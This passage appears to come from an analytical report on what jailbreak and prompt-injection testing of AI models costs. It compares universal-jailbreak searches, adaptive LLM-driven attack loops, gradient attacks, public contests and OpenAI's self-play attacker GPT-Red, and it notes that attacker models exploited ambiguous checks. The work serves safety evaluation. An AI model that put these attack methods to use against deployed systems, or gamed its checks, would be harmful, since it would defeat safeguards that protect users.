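The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any one model, so FAR.AI paid for that work once and used the attacks on every model it tested. This is encouraging for testing many models cheaply, because a few weeks of a skilled person's time could improve every later run, at least until developers learn to block the attacks.

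Random search was almost as good as expert testing at showing where each model was weak. FAR.AI tested Gemini and Grok in each of the five domains and ranked the ten results by attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. The rankings from random and expert attacks had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding different ones. A developer could therefore run a random search first and send its experts to the domains that look weakest.

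But both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, and the correlation covers only two models. An expert who could invent new techniques, or adapt to the model's replies, might find weaknesses that random search misses. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison can't show whether random search would usefully guide experts on those models.

The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 shows why a new release needs tests in every domain. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included about as many or more for Grok 4.5, and random search found more overall for the newer model. A developer who retested only biology, or looked only at the total, would have missed this difference between domains.

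Developers often build safeguards one domain at a time. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave suggested that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He also said that harmful and legitimate questions are easier to tell apart in biology than in chemistry.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

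FAR.AI reports that it is 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The figure is the same for both models in all five domains, and for Gemini and Grok in biology, where the random search found nothing either. Because these models are so different, the figure must come mainly from the test.

When no attack works, W in the cost formula is close to zero and the cost approaches infinity. FAR.AI avoids this by setting W to 3. This follows the rule of three, under which a success rate of up to 3 in 1,000 is still plausible after 1,000 random attacks have failed. At that rate, an attacker would need 333 tries on average, and FAR.AI uses the cost of those tries as a lower bound. The bound therefore depends on how many attacks FAR.AI ran and the cost it assumes for each. If 2,000 attacks had failed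 instead, the bound would have doubled, even though the models would have been no safer.

The bound also seems too high for the attacker FAR.AI describes. Almost no attack on a well-defended model should pass the screen, so the attacker should make about eight attempts per candidate rather than 103. Under the formula, that would reduce the bound by a factor of 13, to about $1,100. But in FAR.AI's table, the bound is nearly the same with a 30-request screen as with no screen. The published figure therefore appears to include all 103 attempts for every candidate, even those the attacker would have dropped after eight.

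This affects the comparison in FAR.AI's announcement, which describes a gap "from $58 to more than $14,000" but compares an average spend with a modelled lower bound. Using modelled costs for both, the gap is from $164 to $14,200, a factor of 87. If the screened bound should be $1,100, the demonstrated gap is only a factor of about seven. The true gap could be much larger, because nobody knows whether the search would ever have succeeded. FAR.AI still has strong evidence that Claude and GPT are harder to break, since 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the other two models and none for Claude or GPT.

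The bound is also an average, so an individual attacker might get lucky. If 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

More importantly, the bound doesn't apply to adaptive attacks. FAR.AI left them out because each one has to search against the live model, which is affordable for a few prompts but not for the whole collection. It acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. A serious attacker would probably try an adaptive attack on Claude or GPT, and the $14,200 figure is not an estimate of that cost.

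### Cheap to fail, expensive to clear

A tester who only wants to know whether a model has a universal jailbreak can stop after finding one. For Grok 4.5, this takes about 16 random attacks on average. Trying each attack on 40 requests takes about 640 first-stage attempts, plus a few hundred at most to confirm the result. Random attacks found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 40,000 first-stage attempts on each model. This showed only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such attacks were likely to be universal. Lowering that limit to 1.5 in 1,000 would take another 40,000 attempts per model.

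So showing that a weak model is unsafe costs much less than clearing a strong one. As developers improve their safeguards, testing each release costs more. They also need better attacks, because once every attack in a collection fails, the collection can no longer distinguish a strong model from a slightly stronger one.

A developer that releases only models that pass testing will pay for at least one full test per release, however quickly earlier versions fail. A test can stop once it finds a universal jailbreak, but the developer then has to fix the problem and test the new version. This repeats until a version passes, which requires running the test to completion.

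A survey that counts every weakness takes more attempts as it finds more weaknesses. FAR.AI kept testing after its first success, and each universal jailbreak required at least 64 more attempts after the first stage. The 697 it found for Gemini and Grok added at least 44,600 attempts, while the attacks on Claude and GPT needed few if any beyond the first stage. Most of this extra counting is unnecessary for a release decision.

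FAR.AI's prices cover the attempts but not the work of building the test. Outside experts in weapons and cybersecurity reviewed 180 of the requests, with two experts rating each one. FAR.AI's own staff labelled 600 responses to check the automated judge, which still missed about a quarter of the successful attacks. Most of this cost is fixed, so an outside group with a leaderboard can spread it over the whole industry's models, while a company that builds its own private test can spread it only over its own.

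### Costs in computing operations

API prices change often and include the provider's profit margin. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the cost of an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. One pass through a language model takes approximately

2 × N × L operations,

where N is the number of weights and L is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. An answer of 250 tokens from a model with eight billion weights takes about four trillion operations. The total also includes any model that writes the attacks and the judge that reads the answers. The judge in this study read about 2,000 tokens for each answer, including its instructions, so judging can take more computation than answering when the target is small.

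This measure shows differences between models that an attack success rate does not. If an attacker breaks one model on the first try and another on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100% after ten tries, but the second took ten times as much work.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models, with up to about eight billion weights each, using three kinds of attack. The template attack puts a harmful request into one of several ready-made framings. The rewriting attack is adaptive, because it uses another AI model to revise the request after each refusal. The gradient attack uses the target's weights to calculate which changes to the prompt will make a harmful answer more likely, so it works directly only on models whose weights the tester has.

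A run consisted of 200 harmful requests with up to ten tries each. The template and rewriting attacks took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor, and the gradient attack took three to ten hours. If renting the processor costs $2 an hour, a run costs $1 to $2 for the cheaper attacks and $6 to $20 for the gradient attack. Running the rewriting attack once on each of the 180 fine-tunes in the earlier example would then cost $180 to $360, as long as the models were this small.

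Adaptive attacks are therefore not always expensive. FAR.AI ruled them out for a large search against flagship models, which had extra layers of protection and were available only through paid services. Someone who has a small model's weights can run an adaptive attack on it for less than the price of lunch. However, Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds to get precise results, which multiplies the cost by ten.

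Their result most relevant to frequent testing comes from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers; preference training, which teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack worked within ten tries.

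| Stage of Tulu 3 | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| After preference training | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |

The model was hardest to break after the first stage, and the next two stages undid much of the improvement. The computation the template attack needed to succeed on half of the requests fell from 52.4 trillion operations per request to 40.9 trillion and then 25.7 trillion. A developer who tested the model after supervised fine-tuning and assumed the result still held at the end would have expected the attack to work on half of the requests, but it worked on nine in ten.

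The measured change also depended on the attack. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, raised the template attack's success rate by 23 percentage points but hardly changed the success rates of the rewriting and gradient attacks. A team that used only the gradient attack, the most expensive of the three, would have concluded that this stage made almost no difference.

In another comparison, testing with the expensive gradient attack revealed a problem that the cheap attacks missed. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of the open model Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. That training reduced the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% and the template attack's from 86% to 83%, but the gradient attack's rose from 36% to 67%. Testers who could afford only the first two would have reported an improvement. The developer of a closed model might still be less concerned about the gradient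 result, because outsiders can't run that attack directly without the model's weights. They can develop one on an open model and hope that it transfers, but in this study a transferred attack worked on only 15% of requests.

The number of operations an attack needs depends on the target model's size as well as its resistance. The gradient attack needed 20 times as many operations to succeed on half of the requests against a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights as against one with half a billion. The larger model has 14 times as many weights, so each token requires about 14 times as much computation. Most of the extra operations would therefore be needed even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps on both models. The experiments also used a small judge model and targets without the filters that protect commercial services, so the operation counts don't apply to a system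 like Claude or GPT.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from leading developers, has used the time its experts need to break a model as a rough measure of safety. Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI. The institute's team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long.

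If an expert costs $150 an hour, breaking the first model would cost $25 and breaking the second more than $1,050. Those models are at least a year old, and the best-defended models have since become harder to break. According to the notes to Gleave's 2026 interview, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models take a determined expert weeks to break. Three 40-hour weeks at the same rate would cost $18,000, close to the $20,000 per campaign assumed earlier. These figures come from different testers who may not have been looking for the same thing, so they don't form a trend line, but they suggest that expert testing of the best-defended models has become much more expensive.

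The time an expert needs also depends on the type of harm and the model's provider. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models at the time also differed between providers, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A budget based on one domain or one provider could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

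More capable models weren't necessarily much harder to break, so a developer can't assume that a new release is safer because it is more capable. Davies presented data from an attack competition in which models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. He credited most of the progress in robustness to companies' investment in safeguards.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are still cheap to break. FAR.AI tries to break each leading open-weight model that comes out, and according to The Cognitive Revolution, it has always succeeded within a few hours. Because the models fail so quickly, expert testing of every major open-weight release is already affordable. Four hours of work at $150 an hour costs $600.

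All of these times are for successful attacks. In December 2025, Davies said that the institute had broken every model it had tested. When experts can't find an attack, they have no natural stopping point, and the bill can grow very large. Anthropic's 2025 tests of its constitutional classifiers, a set of filters for dangerous content, took thousands of hours of red-teaming, according to the title of the paper that *AI Security Leaderboard* cites. Even 2,000 hours would cost $300,000 at the rate used here. A company can justify that expense for a new kind of safeguard that will protect several models. It would be much harder to justify for every release, even though a change to the model or the filter could make the old result less reliable.

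### What agent tests cost

AI agents use tools and work through many steps, so a single trial can last for hours. For example, the AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and tested whether OpenAI's models could break into it without help (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models can do, not how easily someone could misuse the public versions.

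Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve runs at that price would cost about $600, though the slower ones may have cost more. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, these results give 95% confidence that the model's success rate in this setting is above 78%. The setting was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

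The network cost much more than the runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it, and the institute expected it to remain difficult for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded on their first. The institute can still use the network to check whether a weaker model or a fine-tune has reached the same level, and would pay only for the new runs. But it can't use the success rate to tell whether the next flagship is more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Astra, because no model can score higher than one that already succeeds every time.

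## Experiments comparing fixed tests, automated attackers and people

Replacing an expert with a program, or a program with a list of prompts, makes each test cheaper, but the test may miss attacks that the more expensive tester would have found. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much a fixed test can miss. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human testers succeeded in every case the researchers gave them.

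### Zero on the fixed test

Some of the 12 defences add warnings to the model's instructions, and others train the model on examples of attacks. Some put a separate filter around the model, and two use a hidden signal to check whether outside text has disturbed it. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from three automated methods and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

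In one of the automated methods, a search, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes several versions of an attack, a program tries them on the target, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The program then sends selected past attempts and their scores back to Gemini, which revises the attacks. The search can make up to 800 queries per scenario.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading text that an attacker may have planted. The table shows the share of scenarios in which attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded. The fixed test is AgentDojo's standard attack.

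| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Fixed test | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The standard attack succeeded in none of the 80 scenarios, which by the rule of three rules out a success rate above about 4% for that attack. But the search succeeded at least 12 times as often. The fixed test also gave all eight set-ups the same score, so a developer couldn't have used it to choose a defence.

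The search costs far more than the fixed test. At 10 cents per attempt, roughly what FAR.AI paid, the fixed test would cost $8 per model. The search on GPT-5 Mini without a defence would take about 3,500 attempts for the 60 scenarios where it succeeded and 16,000 for the 20 where it failed, costing about $1,950 in total. More than four-fifths of that would be spent on the scenarios where it failed. Nasr and colleagues found that the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries, and a limit of 200 would reduce the cost to about $750. Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence would cost only about $100, because the search succeeded in every scenario, after a median of 13 queries. These rough estimates leave out the cost of the models that write and score the attacks, and agent tasks can cost more than 10 cents each.

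### Measurements from 2026

Later studies have also found gaps between fixed and adaptive tests, but of different sizes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-4B without a defence and with each of seven defences. The most successful fixed attack on each set-up worked in 21.7% of cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack in 41.8%. On another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

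Part of this rise may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have been too expensive. They describe the 40 as a vulnerable subset, so those cases may have been easier to attack by any method. A developer who saves money this way should also report the fixed-attack result for the smaller sample, so that both rates cover the same cases.

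An adaptive attack doesn't always need hundreds of queries. In Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knew how each defence worked and had at most ten rounds to revise a malicious web page. The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against agents that see only screenshots (10 defence set-ups), and about as often against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links (11 set-ups).

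### Whether fixed tests rank models correctly

A fixed test that understates every model's weaknesses could still be useful if it ranked the models correctly. The best evidence that a fixed test can do this comes from a three-week public prompt-injection contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest, with 8.5%.

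Gray Swan then turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a fixed test and ran it on all 13 models. The ranking was broadly the same as in the contest. Claude models were the most robust, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, while open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models were generally weaker. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, did slightly better on the fixed test than Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier.

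A test made from old attacks favours new models, because its attacks were chosen for having broken older models. Gray Swan also ran its fixed test on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the contest. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan kept no more than nine attacks per model in each of the 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 came from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again, removing them would lower the older model's rate only to about 36%. The newer model was therefore better at resisting these attacks, but the test doesn't measure how it would do against attacks designed for it.

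The choice of attacks also determines which models a fixed test can tell apart. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer building a fixed test should collect attacks that have beaten the strongest models. These are expensive to find, since only about 1 in 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The developer should also run each attack several times, because many failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model.

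Fixed tests are less reliable for comparing defences. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HarmBench with prompts prepared in advance and with two automated attackers, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Defence added to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Fixed prompts | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
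| None | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| DRIFT | 16.6% | 50.7% | 79.7% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 47.4% | 87.8% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of the fixed prompts by two-thirds but made almost no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo's. Of the four existing defences, it was the best on the fixed prompts and the worst against AutoDAN-Turbo. The researchers' own defence came first on all three tests and was far ahead on the fixed prompts. So a fixed test can identify a defence that is much better than the others, but its ranking of the rest may not hold for other attacks.

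Fixed tests also have trouble separating strong models, which all score close to zero. Le and colleagues left GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 out of most of their fixed tests for this reason. When they used adaptive attacks, the order of the two models depended on the attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 30% of requests against GLM-5.2 and 19% against Kimi K3, while X-Teaming succeeded on 16% and 28%. Replacing a fixed test with one automated attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either.

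### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Training an attacker against many different models can make it more versatile. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, announced in July 2026. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defender models improve by competing with each other.

In each round, the training software picks a task for a defender model, a harmful goal, and a place where an attacker could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the response. When it submits a final version, programs and AI judges check that the attack stays within the rules, and an attack that breaks them gets no reward. The defender then carries out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one if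 it resists the attack and finishes its task. The software then updates both models before the next round.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods. OpenAI therefore used a varied group of defenders, so that the attacker earned rewards for finding each one's particular weaknesses. In one test with nine defenders, attacks written for one model often failed on the others. Because GPT-Red tailors its attacks to each model, it is more useful for testing new releases, but each release needs a new search. Replaying attacks found on the previous model would cost less but would miss weaknesses specific to the new one.

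### Whether people had the same chance

In OpenAI's copy of Gray Swan's contest, GPT-Red had an 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI's announcement calls these figures shares of scenarios, but its paper calls them average attack success rates. The 13% can't be the share of all human attempts that worked, because that share was no higher than 8.5% for any model in the contest.

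The contestants and GPT-Red worked under different conditions. Both could see a model's response and try again, but the contestants divided their effort among 13 models whose names Gray Swan had hidden, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one target. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part of the contest and received fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-Red's testing tool can also return judges' scores and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, which the contestants didn't have.

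OpenAI's other results show that repeated access to the target helps a lot. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write one attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, so its special training helped too. OpenAI gives no result for skilled people who spent the same effort on GPT-5.1 alone, and the 13% figure doesn't measure that.

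GPT-Red has also worked outside the contest. OpenAI had it attack a programming agent in ten data-theft scenarios that weren't in its training. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

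### Who can afford a trained attacker

An attacker like GPT-Red replaces expert labour on each model with a large upfront cost. Suppose it costs $10 million to train and $200 to run on each model, while an expert campaign costs $20,000 per model. Using the same formula as before, the trained attacker becomes cheaper at 506 models. These prices are invented, but they show why a company with a few flagship releases a year would struggle to justify the expense for testing alone. OpenAI also benefits from using GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, and it could spread the cost further by testing every minor update and fine-tune.

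OpenAI calls GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run. Few other organisations could pay for one like it, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't get it. A smaller developer can still put an ordinary model in a loop that tries attacks and revises them. Nasr and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's results with GPT-5.5 suggest that the loop alone provides much of the improvement. The fixed cost is then mostly the work of setting up scenarios and checking the judge.

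Commercial tools can reduce the set-up work as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a test of the open model Llama Scout with software from the security company Dreadnode. An operator described the goals in ordinary language, and an AI agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours. Even if the operator had watched the whole time at $150 an hour, the labour would have cost $450, or about 6 cents per trial. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the number of trials doesn't show whether an expert would have found something worse.

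### False successes

Automated attackers also create some new work for people. An attacker trained to get a high score may raise the score without achieving the harmful goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this in one experiment and checked all their attacks by hand. OpenAI reports that its attacker models often exploited ambiguous test cases, in which an automatic check could mark a harmless answer as a failure. OpenAI's training rules reject many invalid attacks, but a developer still needs to pay someone to read at least a sample of the successes.

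The judge matters even more in automated behaviour audits, such as those run with Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom. One AI model stages conversations with the target, and another, the judge, rates the target for traits such as deception. It is harder for a program to check whether an answer was deceptive than whether an agent deleted a file. Before relying on the judge's ratings, a developer should compare a sample with human ratings, and repeat the comparison when the judge model changes.

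### Testing with the attacker used in training

OpenAI reports a 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red's direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is weak evidence about other attackers, because neither the training nor the test included methods that GPT-Red never tried.

OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different results.

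| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the copy of Gray Swan's contest | below 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and task types kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% |

The third row is the most useful for judging how well the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one group of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding from training. Some of the recorded failures come from errors in the tests, and OpenAI says these errors can prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Even so, a failure rate of 11% or more is over 200 times the headline figure.

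The replayed human attacks came from a different source, but people wrote them in 2025 for older models. Because the attacks are fixed, GPT-5.6's perfect score doesn't show what the same people could do if they attacked it directly. FAR.AI's search also provides some independent evidence, since none of its 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were fixed too, and they tested whether the model would answer harmful requests, whereas GPT-Red's training concentrated on prompt injection. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages.

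A better test uses attackers that played no part in training. He and colleagues trained a defence against a simulated attacker that earned extra reward for using unfamiliar methods, then tested it with six separate adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded on average 2.92% and 3.75% of the time on their two models, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time. If each attack ran on the same 40 cases as before, those averages are 7 and 9 successes in 240 tries. The sample is small and the researchers chose the attacks themselves, but the result is better evidence about new attackers than a test with the training attacker would be.

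A developer could reserve one attacker for testing and not train on anything it finds. If the developer did train on those findings, it would have to pay for a new attacker before the next release, even if the old one still worked.

### Why the studies disagree about people

Nasr and colleagues concluded that people were still better than automated attackers, while OpenAI found that GPT-Red was far ahead of people. How each study counted human successes explains much more of this difference than the general type of task, since both studies used prompt injection against AI agents.

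Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. People broke all 29, counting a scenario as broken if anyone in the competition succeeded, and the search broke 69%. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So in 2025 an automated attacker could already compete with a skilled individual, but not with the combined attempts of hundreds of people.

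Human attackers look stronger when a study counts the scenarios that anyone broke than when it reports the success rate per attempt. In Gray Swan's contest, only 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

The success rate per attempt also depends on who takes part and how hard they try. In one scenario in Nasr and colleagues' competition, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 43.7% succeeded with the Spotlighting defence. The rate was probably higher with the defence because different people took part or because participants had learned from earlier attempts, not because the defence helped them.

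The studies also used different targets and automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues tested models with added defences, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 alone. The 2025 search used a general-purpose model that wasn't specially trained to attack. GPT-Red came nine months later, started from a much stronger model and went through a huge training run. Automated attackers improved greatly between the two studies, but OpenAI's only measure of people came from an older contest. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

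Other comparisons have similar weaknesses. On Crucible, a platform where people practise attacking AI systems, automated attacks had a success rate of 69.5% and manual ones 47.6%. But users chose their own methods, and those who could write an automated attack may have been more skilled. *AIRTBench* (2025) reports that AI models took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes to solve a challenge that took people 41.6 hours on average. The human times probably include long breaks, because the figure for another challenge, which none of the models solved, was 2,439.9 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

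Developers still pay for human testing. According to the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had run its contest six times by August 2026, with partners including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several developers are also sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on commercial agents.

Such contests can be cheap per model. Dziemian and colleagues describe one with $40,000 in prizes, or about $3,100 for each of the 13 models and 15 cents per attempt. The cost per attempt is close to what FAR.AI paid for automated attempts, but it excludes the cost of running the models and the time of contestants who won nothing. A developer could afford this for every flagship release. For the 8,530 public adapters in Kliukovkin's count, the prizes alone would cost about $26 million, and each adapter would need a share of a few hundred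 people's time.

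## Cheap proxies and the errors they make

Even an automated search that uses an ordinary model as the attacker can cost hundreds of dollars per model tested. A provider with thousands of fine-tunes needs something cheaper, and researchers have tried to predict a model's test results from its internal activity or from its responses to a handful of prompts. These cheap measurements are proxies, and all of them make errors. How much the errors matter depends on whether the tester wants to rank many models, compare two versions of one model, or find the most dangerous fine-tune in a large collection.

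### Reading internal states

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, propose a way to estimate a model's safety without an attacker, a judge or any generated text.

It starts with four kinds of stored conversation: ordinary chats, recorded jailbreak attempts, the same harmful requests asked plainly, and copies of the jailbreak attempts in which a fixed refusal replaces the assistant's replies. As the model reads each conversation, the software records its activations, the numbers its layers compute, just before each assistant turn. These numbers trace a path over the conversation. The ordinary chats define a region of normal activity, and at each step the software measures the angle between the path and the direction leading straight out of that region. A small angle means the conversation is moving the model away from its normal state.

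The software then compares the angles from different kinds of conversation, one stretch of the path at a time. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The final score is the average of two ratios:

- how far jailbreak attempts separate from ordinary chats, divided by how far the plain harmful requests do
- the smallest separation between jailbreak attempts and ideal refusals along the path, divided by the largest.

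Lin and colleagues compared these scores with the results of conventional tests, which used 20 attacks plus plain requests and more than 7,000 test cases. Their results table lists 36 open-weight models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. They report that N-GLARE reproduced the conventional tests' safety rankings using less than 1% of the tokens and running time.

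The token saving is partly an artifact of counting, because each pass through a stored example counts as one token, however long the example is. Reading a token takes as many operations as writing one, by the formula given earlier. The real savings come from dropping the attacker and the judge, and from reading many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

The claim about rankings is harder to accept. For the 35 models that have both ratios, the average of the two has a Kendall correlation of only about 0.1 with the table's overall safety score, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest N-GLARE score of the 35 and the third-highest safety score. The table may contain errors, since two different models have identical N-GLARE values. The paper also reports its closest matches within smaller groups of models. Still, a developer should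 check the method before relying on it to rank unfamiliar models.

Model rankings also depend on which stored attacks are used. When Lin and colleagues swapped one attack dataset for another, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.54, so the swap reversed the order of nearly a quarter of model pairs on average.

In the experiment more relevant to fine-tunes, Lin and colleagues trained LoRA variants of a single base model to be safer or less safe and tracked their N-GLARE scores during training. In one comparison, the score changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, by a median of about four training steps. But it changed before the frequency of unsafe answers about as often as after it, so it wasn't an early sign of them. Because the training targeted safety directly, the experiment also doesn't show whether the score would detect the side effects of training on,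 say, customer-service logs.

N-GLARE also rated Qwen3-4B-SafeRL as safer than the ordinary Qwen3-4B. But in tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, the SafeRL version resisted two attacks better and a third worse, and no single score could show both changes.

### Ten prompts instead of hundreds

Another way to save money is to keep the fixed test set but use less of it. Almost every model passes the easy prompts and almost every model fails the hardest ones, so neither kind helps much to tell models apart. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, identifies the prompts that do. It assumes that the probability of a safe answer is

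P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

θ is the model's level of safety and b is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering safely. a is the prompt's discrimination, which determines how sharply that chance changes around this point. The information that one answer provides about θ is

a² × P × (1 − P).

A prompt that a model passes half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as one with the same discrimination that it passes 99% of the time. The tester first runs the full set on many models to estimate a and b for each prompt. The tester can then give every new model the same short list or use adaptive testing, which picks each prompt based on the model's answers so far. Adaptive testing only chooses from existing prompts, so it isn't an adaptive attack.

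In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and 192 models. They chose prompts using three-quarters of the models and checked the predictions on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, with errors 18% to 34% smaller than those from ten random prompts. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with rankings from the full benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost.

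Careful selection helps less as the number of prompts grows. With 50 prompts, random choice estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on six benchmarks, two of which the other study cites as sources of test material. The table shows how many adaptively chosen prompts they needed for a rank correlation of about 0.90.

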